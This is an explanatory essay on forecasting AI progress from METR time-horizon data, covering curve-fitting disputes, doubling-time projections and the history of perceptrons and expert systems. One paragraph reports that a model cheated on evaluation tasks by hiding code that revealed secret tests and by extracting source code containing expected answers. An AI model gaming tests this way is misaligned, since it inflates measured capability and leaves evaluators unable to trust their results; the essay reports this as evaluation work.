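The gap between the scores of 27 and 340 depends heavily on Ge and colleagues' use of squared error on the raw times. If a curve misses every model by 20%, it misses GPT-4, with a horizon of about 4 minutes, by 0.8 minutes, or 0.64 when squared. It misses a model with a horizon of 160 minutes by 32 minutes, or 1,024 when squared. The second model therefore counts 1,600 times as much as the first, although the percentage error is the same. Minimising this measure means fitting the last few models closely and nearly ignoring the rest. Those few models had gained a roughly steady number of minutes per month, which an S-curve can fit well because its middle is nearly straight.

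METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 20% miss counts the same whether the horizon is short or long. METR did not intend its exponential to do well on the other measure. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the comparison isn't fair.

Their results also show how much the fitting method matters. They tried a version of the two-part model in which base and reasoning both grow exponentially. With a tiny reasoning term, this version can match METR's simple exponential almost perfectly, so it should fit at least as well, but its error was 2,875, more than eight times METR's. The main difference is that they fitted it to the models' successes and failures on individual tasks instead of to the horizons. If a change of method can produce an eightfold difference in error between two curves of the same general shape, a twelvefold difference isn't much evidence about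 which shape is right.

When an S-curve and an exponential are fitted in the same way, the best S-curve always matches the data at least as well as the best exponential, even if the true trend is exponential. This is because a logistic curve with an extremely high ceiling is indistinguishable from an exponential over the period of the data. The S-curve's extra parameter will also fit some small deviation in the last few points, and only data not used in the fitting can show whether that deviation was more than noise.

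*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* avoids most of these problems and reaches a more useful result. It estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty together, then used the same method to fit four curves for how ability grows over time. One curve made the horizon grow exponentially, two allowed faster than exponential growth, and one levelled off. All four fitted the data about equally well, but their forecasts differed. The exponential version reached month-long tasks around September 2028 and the fastest version around November 2027, while the version with a ceiling almost never reached them.

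On this evidence, Ge and colleagues were right that the record is compatible with a plateau, but wrong to think they could use it to predict when progress would level off.

### What the next models did

The paper plots the S-curve's ceiling but doesn't give its value. On a logistic curve, the ceiling is twice the height at the inflection point. A rough refit to METR's older values puts the ceiling at about 200 minutes.

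Before the paper came out, METR had already estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, above the supposed ceiling (*Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*). The paper's analysis stops at GPT-5.1 Codex Max, which OpenAI released a few days before Opus 4.5. METR's estimate wasn't conclusive, though. METR warned that it had too few long tasks to put a reliable upper limit on Opus 4.5's time horizon, and even on the newer task suite, the interval starts at 170 minutes, below the supposed ceiling.

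The next results were much harder to reconcile with the curve. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) gives at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. These are roughly four and five times the curve's ceiling.

Part of the difference comes from METR's change of task suite, since Ge and colleagues used the old one. The new suite has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 tasks of eight hours or longer, up from 14. The change raised Opus 4.5's horizon by 11%, from 4 hours 49 minutes to 5 hours 20 minutes. The effect varies between models, but even if the new tasks had raised every value by half, the ceiling would have risen only to about five hours.

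The two-part model did better, though probably not well enough. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential, which doubles every seven months, until about July 3, 2026. Even starting from Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, that rate gives only about seven hours for February 2026, when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours, so the slow exponential was also too low. People at METR also underestimated progress in 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by someone who now works there, reports that forecasts made on January 14 already felt much too conservative a month later.

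Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) ran the kind of test that the S-curve paper lacked. It fitted eight curves to the early part of each record, checked how well each predicted the following months, and repeated this with one more data point each time. On three of four measures, including METR's horizons, separate trends for reasoning models and other models predicted best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with only five attempts at each, showed no acceleration. None of the eight curves had a ceiling, however, so Epoch did not test whether growth would level off.

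All this rules out a ceiling of three hours, but not one of, say, 320 hours, about two months of full-time work. At Mythos Preview's 16 hours, a logistic curve with that ceiling would be at 5% of its maximum and only 5% below the exponential it followed early on. If it initially doubled every four months, it would reach its inflection point 17 months after that. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so for now it would be hard to detect such a curve bending even after it had started to.

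### Flattening too soon and rising too long

Astral Codex Ten lists the paper first and solar power second among trends that forecasters expected to level off too soon. In successive editions of the *World Energy Outlook*, the International Energy Agency projected that yearly solar installations would stay about level or fall, but solar power kept growing at much the same rate. The agency presents its projections as scenarios based on government policies, which excuses some of the error but doesn't excuse projections that were repeatedly too low.

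For countries with falling birth rates, the United Nations repeatedly projected that the decline would slow down, but the rates kept falling at about the same speed. The forecasters were right that a birth rate can't fall forever. South Korea's may have levelled off in 2025, but Colombia's and Chile's were still falling.

The opposite mistake, expecting a trend to continue when it is about to end, is also easy to find. The clock speeds of desktop processors doubled at least every two years through the 1990s and reached about 3 gigahertz in 2002. At that rate they would have reached about 3,000 gigahertz by 2022, but the fastest processors that year ran at less than 6. Heat was the main obstacle, and it had hardly slowed the trend until shortly before the trend ended. The number of calculations a chip could do per second still grew exponentially, because manufacturers put more processing units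 on each chip, so a 2002 extrapolation of that measure would have been roughly right.

Anyone who expected the airspeed record to keep rising after the ramjet would simply have been wrong.

Exponential forecasts are much safer over short periods. If a logistic trend with an early doubling time of four months has reached 5% of its ceiling, an exponential forecast for four months ahead, or one doubling, will be about 5% too high. A forecast for 20 months ahead, or five doublings, will be about two and a half times the true value.

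### When a ceiling can be known in advance

People sometimes know a ceiling early, but they learn it from something other than the curve of past data. The size of the population limits an epidemic, and an aeronautical engineer could work out the top speed of a ramjet without looking at past speed records.

Modis adds that the forecaster must know what is growing, and that it should be a well-defined "species" that multiplies and competes for a limited resource. He gives the example of Microsoft, where a curve fitted to quarterly revenue predicts a dramatically different future from one fitted to total revenue since the company's founding. The right choice depends on whether the company is a passing product or a permanent institution, and the data don't show which it is. Language models present the same difficulty, because reasoning training may have made them a new species. Ge and colleagues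 sensibly gave reasoning its own curve, but they had only about a year of data to fit it.

Nobody has identified such a limit for the time horizon, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* questions whether any such scale measures the underlying capability at all. People can name limits on chips, money and data, but these more clearly restrict how fast developers can push the technique than how far it can go.

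Ge and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They say the shape of the curve after 2026 depends on whether there will be another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that only knowledge of the field can answer this. Modis offers a partial answer. When marketers asked him what would happen to his forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. They said "many times," and he told them that the forecast therefore already allowed for it. METR's exponential allows for breakthroughs in the same way, but reasoning is the only one of its size since 2019 that Ge and colleagues model separately, so we cannot yet say that such breakthroughs have happened many times.

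## How are progress records turned into long-run forecasts?

People who forecast when AI will complete single tasks that take a person a month or a year mostly use the same method. They choose a measure, decide which years of the record to use, fit a trend to those years, decide what level would matter, and calculate when the trend reaches it. Many then adjust the date for changes they expect, such as slower growth in computing. The arithmetic is easy, but two careful people can get dates years apart from the same data because the choices are hard.

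### From twelve hours to a month of work

METR's time horizon is the usual measure, and Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of 12 hours in February 2026 is a convenient starting point. If the threshold is a month of full-time work, or 167 hours, the horizon has to grow by a factor of 13.9, which takes log₂ 13.9 = 3.8 doublings. Reaching a working year of 2,000 hours takes 7.4 doublings.

How long that lasts depends on the doubling time. In January 2026 METR (2026) published three, which differ only in the year when the fit begins:

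| Fit begins in | Doubling time | Growth per year | Wait for 167 hours | Wait for 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6x | 25 months (early 2028) | 48 months (early 2030) |
| 2023 | 131 days | 6.9x | 16 months (mid-2027) | 32 months (late 2028) |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17x | 11 months (January 2027) | 21 months (late 2027) |

The choice of starting year moves the work-month by more than a year and the work-year by more than two.

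These doubling times predate March 2026, when METR corrected a fault in its fitting method. METR (2026) reported that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' horizons by less. This makes the fitted trend less steep, so the doubling times in the table are probably a little too short for the models they cover. Adding newer, stronger models to the data then had the opposite effect. With data up to April 2026, Poleg lists METR's fitted doubling times as about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

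A trend fitted to a long period averages out bursts and lulls, while one fitted to a short period shows the current pace. Starting the fit in 2024 is a little suspect because people chose that year after seeing the trend steepen there. But METR had already suspected a speed-up in its first report, based on only six models, and results from later models supported this.

Newer results allow an early check on the table. On November 20, 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks, some much longer than before, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) describe in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), relaying a report by The Information in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now do tasks of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Astra came out about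 seven months after Opus 4.6. Over that time, the three rates would extend Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to about 25, 37 and 62 hours. The middle projection is closest to a work week of about 40 hours. This is only one comparison, between models that METR tested on different tasks, but METR had at least published the rates beforehand.

### How solid are the twelve hours?

METR first estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 14.5 hours, with an interval of 6 to nearly 98 hours, according to Aigazine. It later corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes. At the middle rate, a forecast that starts from 6 hours reaches a work-month in 21 months, while one that starts from 98 hours reaches it in three.

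The interval is so wide because METR has few long tasks. None of the 228 tasks takes a person more than 30 hours. Of the 31 that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. Judging by the tasks that have both an estimate and a timing, about 80% of METR's estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates will include many overestimates, so the longest tasks are probably shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of the best models.

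Because there is so little data on long tasks, results on short tasks affect the estimated horizon in odd ways. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task under 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed results were strictly better than the real ones. Opus 4.6 had failed a few very easy tasks, and the fitting program can only accommodate those failures by making the whole curve shallower, so the curve drops to 50% at a longer task length. Removing the failures makes the curve steeper, which shortens the horizon.

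The estimate also depends on the mix of tasks. Removing the tasks that METR has made public lowers Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of that drop comes from RE-Bench, a set of five machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. If METR also allows for errors in task lengths, the estimate falls to 5 hours 20 minutes, though METR warns against taking that figure too seriously.

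Starting a forecast at 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours adds 1.2 doublings, which delays the work-month by only three to eight months. An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor would shift the trend line without changing its slope, but these errors seem to affect mainly the newest models. METR found that errors in task lengths had little effect on the 50% horizons of models before Opus 4.5. If only the latest points are too high, the real trend is slower, and distant forecast dates move back much more than near ones.

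Models can also cheat. METR (2026) reported in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up. The horizon should measure what a model can do within the rules, but METR has to judge more runs by hand as models get better at finding ways around the rules.

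Each set of tasks also stops being a useful measure of progress once models can solve nearly all of them. METR (2026) called its enlarged suite "nearly saturated" in a progress report for February, a month after releasing it. A record longer than a few years therefore has to combine results from several tests, and errors in linking them look just like changes in the pace of progress.

### Is ten times longer ten times harder?

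METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human, so each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption on METR's data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems by fitting a curve that could bend to match the results.

They found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes and is close to a straight line elsewhere. A 25-minute task is therefore typically not much harder for an AI system than a 3-minute one. A system whose horizon goes from 3 minutes to 30 has improved much less than one whose horizon goes from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

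The trend still appears when the systems' estimated ability is not converted to minutes. Nguyen and Fithian plotted that ability directly and got a graph almost identical to METR's original. This suggests that something has risen steadily, even if human working time is an imperfect way to describe it.

A bigger problem with the forecast is that 167 hours is far outside the range that METR's 228 tasks covered. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why the straight line should continue for longer tasks. Models will get from week-long to month-long tasks quickly if there is another flat stretch between them, but could take years if the line gets steeper there, and we can't tell which will happen from results on tasks of up to 30 hours.

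Some critics doubt that capability has any natural scale. After the correction, Opus 4.5's time horizon was a little under 5 hours and Opus 4.6's was about 12. Measured in hours, this one update was a bigger advance than everything from the first computer to Opus 4.5, which is implausible. On a logarithmic scale it was 1.3 doublings, which sounds more reasonable but doesn't prove that doublings are the right unit. People take disproportionately longer on problems near the edge of their ability. If the time they need grows exponentially with difficulty, a model that improves at a constant rate will have an exponentially growing horizon.

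The choice of scale affects when a model is forecast to reach a threshold, such as being able to do a month of work, even though the threshold itself doesn't depend on the scale. A trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another, so extending a straight line on each gives different dates.

The mix of tasks in each measure may have affected the choice of 2024 as a starting year. METR's shortest tasks come mostly from a different collection than its longer ones. If the longer tasks separate strong models from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will seem to speed up when models move from the shorter tasks to the longer ones. Epoch's index added many new reasoning tests at about the time reasoning models arrived, which could have had a similar effect. So the two measures could agree about the speed-up partly because they share a flaw. We don't know how much of the speed-up this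 explains, but the gains since 2024 are too large for it to explain all of them.

### What would a month of work mean?

The 12 hours is the length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds half the time. Employers usually want more than that. METR's curve also gives the length for 80% success:

80% horizon = 50% horizon × (1/4)^(1/β)

Here β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon. Going from 70 minutes to 167 hours takes 7.2 doublings, so the waits become 21, 31 and 46 months, nearly twice as long as for the 50% horizon. This assumes that both horizons grow at the same rate, as METR says they roughly have.

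The unit also needs careful interpretation. The human times in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are those of a skilled person who is new to the project, like a recent hire. Someone who knows the code would be much faster. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. METR also expects horizons on other kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude from those on software.

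The tasks that models can complete reliably are much shorter in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam collected what OpenAI and Google have published about their own researchers' use of AI. He finds that the models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Forecasts that convert Epoch's index into METR horizons predict horizons 33 and 41 times as long. METR had expected a gap of up to tenfold because people are faster on work they know well.

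If the gap stayed at 33-fold, it would delay the forecast date by five doublings, or between 15 and 33 months. Naam thinks the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly than forecast between June and October.

The results for longer tasks are different. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better in October than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the task length they could handle more than doubled in seven months. On a curve of METR's type, the rise on two-to-four-hour tasks corresponds to between 1.5 and 2.3 doublings in task length, or one every three to four and a half months. That is about METR's pace, though from a much lower level, since agents in October had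 an even chance of success on tasks of roughly two hours.

Naam's and OpenAI's figures don't necessarily conflict. An agent that keeps failing some short tasks, perhaps because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke, will have a short 80% horizon however much it improves on long ones. Naam corrects for such failures, but the correction is uncertain. Researchers may also have given agents different tasks in October than in March. For now, the evidence from real work seems to justify lowering the level of the trend substantially, but how fast the trend rises is still disputed.

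A month of research also includes decisions that nobody can check automatically. METR tested models on some of these in its November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review report that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the worked example forecasts when AI can do month-long tasks that a program can mark. Whether that includes a month of a researcher's job depends on how much of the job is like those tasks.

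### How errors grow with distance

Even with a perfect measure of progress, a forecaster would face random variation. In 2016 Doyne Farmer and François Lafond calculated how much this variation matters for technologies that improve exponentially. Suppose the logarithm of the measure rises each year by a fixed amount plus a random shock whose effect is permanent. If each year's shock has variance σ², the shocks over τ years have a total variance of σ²τ.

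The forecaster also has to estimate the fixed amount, from m past yearly changes. The variance of that estimate is σ²/m. But the same mistake enters every year of the forecast, so after τ years it is τ times as large, and its variance is σ²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the forecast error = σ² (τ + τ²/m)

To put numbers on it, suppose a typical yearly shock is half a doubling. The table gives the factor by which a forecast will typically be too high or too low:

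| Years ahead | 2 years of data | 7 years of data | 30 years of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5x | 1.4x | 1.4x |
| 5 | 4.3x | 2.8x | 2.3x |
| 10 | 15x | 5.5x | 3.5x |

A short record is nearly as good as a long one for forecasting next year. The length of the record matters more for longer forecasts, because the second term exceeds the first once the forecast covers more years than the record. For reasoning models, which have a two-year record, this happens when forecasting more than two years ahead.

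As under Laplace's rule, more frequent releases don't improve the forecast here, because they add steps to the period being forecast as well as to the record. Extra models do reduce measurement error, which the formula doesn't account for.

It also assumes that the fixed amount never changes. A forecaster who is unsure of that assumption or of the measure should expect larger errors than the table shows.

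### Doublings that get shorter

The AI Futures Project made the best-known forecast from METR's trend. Its *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month story in which AI soon takes over the work of improving AI. None of its authors had 2027 as their median forecast, but they considered the year plausible and published a model to support it.

One branch of the model uses the usual method. It extends the trend from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes to estimate when AI will reach the level of a "superhuman coder", which can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply. One of the two main forecasters set the threshold at a horizon of 1.5 months and the other at ten years. The difference is 6.3 doublings, or one and a half to three and a half years at METR's rates, so this judgement affects the forecast about as much as anything in the data.

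Each forecaster also gave roughly a 40% chance that doublings get shorter as they go. There is a reason to expect this. Someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills for a two-year project, whereas going from one minute to two may require new ones. But the mathematics is dramatic. Suppose the first doubling takes 131 days and each one takes 10% less time than the last. The time for n doublings is

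131 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1 days

The horizon then reaches a work-month in 14 months instead of 16, and a work-year in 23 instead of 32. As n grows, 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 1,310 days, so the horizon becomes infinite after about 43 months.

A computational physicist who went through the model's code in 2025 thought its structure was hard to justify. He pointed out that every simulation started from a horizon of exactly 15 minutes, although METR's own estimates have wide error bars. More seriously, he drew two curves that both grew faster than an exponential, had the same number of adjustable parameters, and fitted the past closely, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months.

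The AI Futures Project accepted some of the physicist's points and promised changes, but disagreed about method. Its best defence is that publishing a model lets other people find out which assumption matters. After the group released a new version in December 2025, one user set it so that each doubling took the same amount of time, and the forecast date for fully automated coding was then as late as 2042. This confirms the physicist's main complaint. The early dates come largely from assuming that doublings get shorter, and the data provide little evidence for or against that assumption.

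The usual reason for adjusting a trend upwards is that AI now helps with AI research. METR spent almost three months examining this inside Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI but was very unsure of that number. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders cannot verify much of this.

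A forecaster should be careful about multiplying a trend by a speed-up taken from another source. Recent models already benefited from AI's help, so a trend that includes them contains some of the speed-up, and the adjustment would count it twice. Halving the 89-day doubling time, which covers nearly the same baseline period, would have had models reaching a work-month in about August 2026, but by November METR had the best public models at about a work week. Anthropic's unreleased models may be further along, and Naam notes that part of the company's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

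### Forecasting without a trend

Erdil distrusts extrapolation for tasks AI can't yet do, but grants that it is often the better method for tasks AI can already do at a basic level. He gives examples of how wider use of it has gone wrong. In 2012 the economist Robin Hanson asked AI experts what fraction of the distance to human-level ability their field had covered in the past 20 years. At the pace they reported, human-level AI was a century or more away. In 2013 Frey and Osborne assumed that computers would only do tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, shortly before neural networks made that unnecessary.

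Erdil also examines a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Language models could affect tasks that make up about 20% of American work, measured by wages, and automating 23% of those tasks would be profitable, which amounts to 4.6% of all work. Acemoglu assumed that automating this work saves 30% of labour costs, or about 15% of total costs, which raises productivity by 17.6%. Multiplying 4.6% by 17.6% gives 0.8%, close to his published estimate of a 0.7% gain in output over ten years. Erdil thinks this is reasonable for a slightly better version of the models of 2024, but the forecast assumes that the range of tasks AI can do will barely grow in a decade.

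Like Erdil, the futurist Ray Kurzweil started from the computing power of the human brain. In 1999 he estimated it at about 10¹⁶ operations a second and extended Moore's law to forecast human-level AI in 2029. This approach is better suited to abilities that don't exist yet, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of benchmark. But nobody can check it along the way, whereas a METR-style forecast can be tested against each new model. Kurzweil's forecast could look right or wrong for thirty years without anyone learning much about his method.

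Another option is to ask a panel of experts, who can weigh a trend against reasons why it might break and don't have to agree on a measure. But it is often hard to tell why panellists believe what they do, so forecasters learn less from a wrong answer.

### How the forecasts have done

People have checked *AI 2027* against several measures and reached different conclusions. In August 2025, a discussion in tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, compared the scenario with the newly released GPT-5. In the scenario, models would score 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing bugs in real software, by the end of that month. The best actual score was about 75%, up from 64% when the scenario was published, so progress had been about half as fast as in the scenario.

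GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, while the group's curve, in which each doubling took less time than the last, reached four hours at the end of 2025. One commenter took this as strong evidence against the curve because he couldn't see how any model would close the gap that year, and none did. But Naam's version of METR's chart puts Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026, so the curve was only a few months early, though the comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime. The curve later ran further ahead of the measured results. According to Naam, the scenario had AI doing tasks that take people months by November 2026. METR's figure then was about a week, even at 50% success.

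In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi interprets METR's report on Anthropic as showing that the speed of research is several months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. So *AI 2027* overestimated how quickly models would become able to work on their own, and perhaps underestimated how much they would speed up research. Both conclusions rely on uncertain measurements, and the second also relies on evidence that Anthropic has withheld.

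More cautious forecasters have mostly underestimated progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in forecasting contests, how likely AI was to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave it 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%, and AI reached that level in July 2025. Both groups had also given low odds to the scores that models reached on other benchmarks, which makes the misses less likely to be chance alone. According to thezvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

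Simple extrapolation has also underestimated progress. One group measured how long a task models can do without writing out any reasoning. It used data from 2019 to April 2026, and its median forecast was that this horizon could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The range is wide because Astra scored near the test's upper limit, but even the low end is above the forecast for 2028.

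These results suggest that, over a year or two, extending the recent trend worked better than expecting it to fade or expecting each doubling to come faster than the last. They are less informative about longer forecasts, because errors grow the further ahead one forecasts and the same few surprises, especially reasoning models, caused most of the misses. METR first published its trend in March 2025, so nobody can check a five-year forecast from it before 2030.

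## How have earlier verdicts on learning techniques turned out?

People have been judging learning techniques since the 1950s, and many of those judgements are old enough to check. Most researchers gave up on neural networks twice before they became the field's dominant technique. In the 1980s companies put about a billion dollars a year into expert systems, and most of those companies were disappointed. Since 2022 several writers have suggested that language models were close to a limit. The models have kept improving, though some of the critics' complaints still hold.

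### What the perceptron book proved

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced the perceptron, an early neural network, in the late 1950s. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold. It adjusts the weights after each error. Rosenblatt (1958) told readers of his laboratory's magazine that they were about to witness the birth of a machine "capable of perceiving, recognizing, and identifying its surroundings without any human training or control".

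Papert, who in 1968 had challenged Hubert Dreyfus to say exactly where the limits of AI were, soon did this himself for perceptrons. He and his MIT colleague Marvin Minsky published *Perceptrons* in 1969. The result that everyone remembers concerns XOR, a function of two inputs that is "yes" when exactly one of them is on. Suppose a perceptron with weights w₁ and w₂ and threshold θ could compute it. Then:

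- With both inputs off, the answer is no, so 0 ≤ θ.
- With only one input on, the answer is yes, so w₁ > θ and w₂ > θ.
- With both on, the answer is no, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ θ.

The second line implies that w₁ + w₂ is more than 2θ. Since θ isn't negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w₁ + w₂ is more than θ. This contradicts the third line, so no choice of weights works.

Minsky and Papert also proved a more general result about machines that apply many small detectors to a picture and compare a weighted sum of their outputs with a threshold. Such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd only if at least one detector covers the whole picture. The proof averages the weighted sum over every rearrangement of the picture's n points. This average depends only on the number of black points, and it is a polynomial in that number whose degree is at most the number of points the widest detector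 covers. As the number of black points goes from 0 to n, the right answer changes n times, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times and its degree must be at least n. XOR is the case n = 2.

This limit is real, but a network can overcome it with a middle layer whose units each receive every input. Three units are enough for XOR. One comes on if either input is on, another comes on if both are, and the third comes on if the first unit is on and the second is off. Minsky and Papert doubted that larger networks would do much better, but they did not prove it. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), even Marcus, a long-standing critic of neural networks, calls their doubts "unduly pessimistic" in hindsight.

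### Did one book kill the field?

The usual account is that Minsky and Papert's book turned researchers away from perceptrons. IISc Connect's *The Perceptron* (2026) still credits the book with triggering the first AI winter, a long slump in funding and interest. Senator's *Implications for AI Research* (2026) likewise says that researchers largely abandoned them once Minsky and Papert had shown that perceptrons couldn't compute XOR.

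The slump also affected programs based on logic, the main rival to neural networks, which is one reason to doubt that a theorem about perceptrons caused it. In Senator's own account, the first winter came in the mid-1970s because those programs couldn't cope with real problems.

The XOR problem was also too easy to solve to explain why neural networks died out in the 1960s. A reader of Yuxi Liu's essay *The Perceptron Controversy* recalls designing a two-layer solution within minutes of hearing the story, then noticing that a single perceptron can compute NAND ("not both"), from which any logical function can be built. Liu argues that neural networks died out because nobody could scale them up, and revived in the 1980s when a new training method made scaling possible.

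Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, puts more weight on institutions. Specialists could interpret the proofs in *Perceptrons* in different ways. In his view, symbolic AI, which works with explicit symbols and rules, was establishing itself at the time with its own funding and authorities, and this led people to read the proofs as showing that neural networks had no future.

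Liu and Olazaran can both be right, because they explain different things. Olazaran explains why people took a result about simple perceptrons as a verdict on all neural networks, and Liu explains why nobody proved those people wrong by building a better network.

### What had been missing

In the 1960s nobody had an efficient way to train a network with several layers. A perceptron's units are either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually doesn't change the output, which leaves no hint about which way to adjust the weight. The effect of a weight in the middle of the network also depends on everything after it.

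Backpropagation solves both problems. It uses units whose output varies smoothly and works backwards from the error E at the end. For a weight w that feeds a unit with output h, the chain rule from calculus gives

∂E/∂w = ∂E/∂h × ∂h/∂w

The method has already calculated the first factor from the layer above by the time it reaches this weight, and the second factor is local to the unit. One backward pass is therefore enough to calculate how every weight in the network should change. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in 1986, though they weren't the first to find it. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, their paper made it popular and set off a new wave of enthusiasm.

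The commenters on Liu's essay disagree about whether this could have happened 20 years earlier. One estimates that TD-Gammon, a successful backgammon network of the 1990s, took about 2 × 10¹³ operations to train, and claims that $10,000 worth of 1970 hardware could have done this in a day. That price is far too low. The fastest computer of 1969, the CDC 7600, cost about $5 million and would have needed about 23 days at roughly 10 million operations a second. The same commenter more plausibly suggests a special machine that updated 10,000 weights 10,000 times a second, which would have finished in a little over two days. A computer engineer replies that such hardware would have been very expensive, because a network uses all its weights for every answer, while an ordinary program reuses the same small circuit.

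A rich laboratory could perhaps have trained a small network around 1970 if anyone there had known how. The training method was the main thing missing for small problems, but larger ones also needed computing power and data that didn't exist until much later.

Minsky and Papert didn't change their minds in 1986. Liu's *Reading Perceptron Book* describes how they reissued *Perceptrons* in 1988 with a new prologue and epilogue because they thought people had missed its lesson and history was repeating itself. Papert's *One AI or Many?* (1988) warned against assuming that a mechanism found in many systems must explain them all.

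### Neglect, and then ImageNet

Neural networks looked promising for a while. By the mid-1990s, networks designed by Yann LeCun were reading cheques for American banks, and at one point they read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the country. But the same approach did badly on larger and more complex images, and many researchers moved on to support vector machines, which have a more elegant mathematical theory. The Understanding AI history describes a 2008 Princeton course that left its writer with the impression that neural networks had become a backwater.

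Fei-Fei Li was working on ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. She and a student calculated that the labelling would take more than 18 years, then found that they could pay people online to do it in two. Li then set up a yearly contest on part of the collection. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, but the second winner barely improved on the first, and Li began to wonder whether ImageNet had been a mistake. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto, included the correct label among its top five guesses for 85% of the pictures, ten percentage points better than the 2011 winner.

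AlexNet's design was close to that of LeCun's networks from the 1990s. One from 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 adjustable parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million. Two graphics chips, built for video games, trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor could have. LeCun could not have trained such a network in the early 1990s because he had neither the chips nor enough training images.

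One reader of the history commented that the conventional wisdom had been right, because the parts of AlexNet worked well only in combination. The conventional wisdom was a fair description of what neural networks could do in 2008, but it failed as a prediction because the missing parts were coming for reasons unrelated to neural networks.

### Expert systems

An expert system has two parts, a list of rules from a specialist and a general program that applies them. In a system for configuring computers, one rule might be "if the order includes a second disk drive, add a controller" and another "if there is a controller, check the power supply". The program can start from the order and follow the rules forwards, or start from a possible conclusion and look for rules that would support it. Unlike neural networks, most of these systems learned nothing from data, so they are an imperfect comparison.

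Expert systems had real early success. Digital Equipment Corporation used one called R1 to configure its minicomputers, and others searched for metal deposits, worked out the structure of chemicals or diagnosed diseases. Senator, who compares their history with that of language models, puts investment in them at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. Companies sold special workstations for running the systems, as well as "shells", which were expert systems without the rules.

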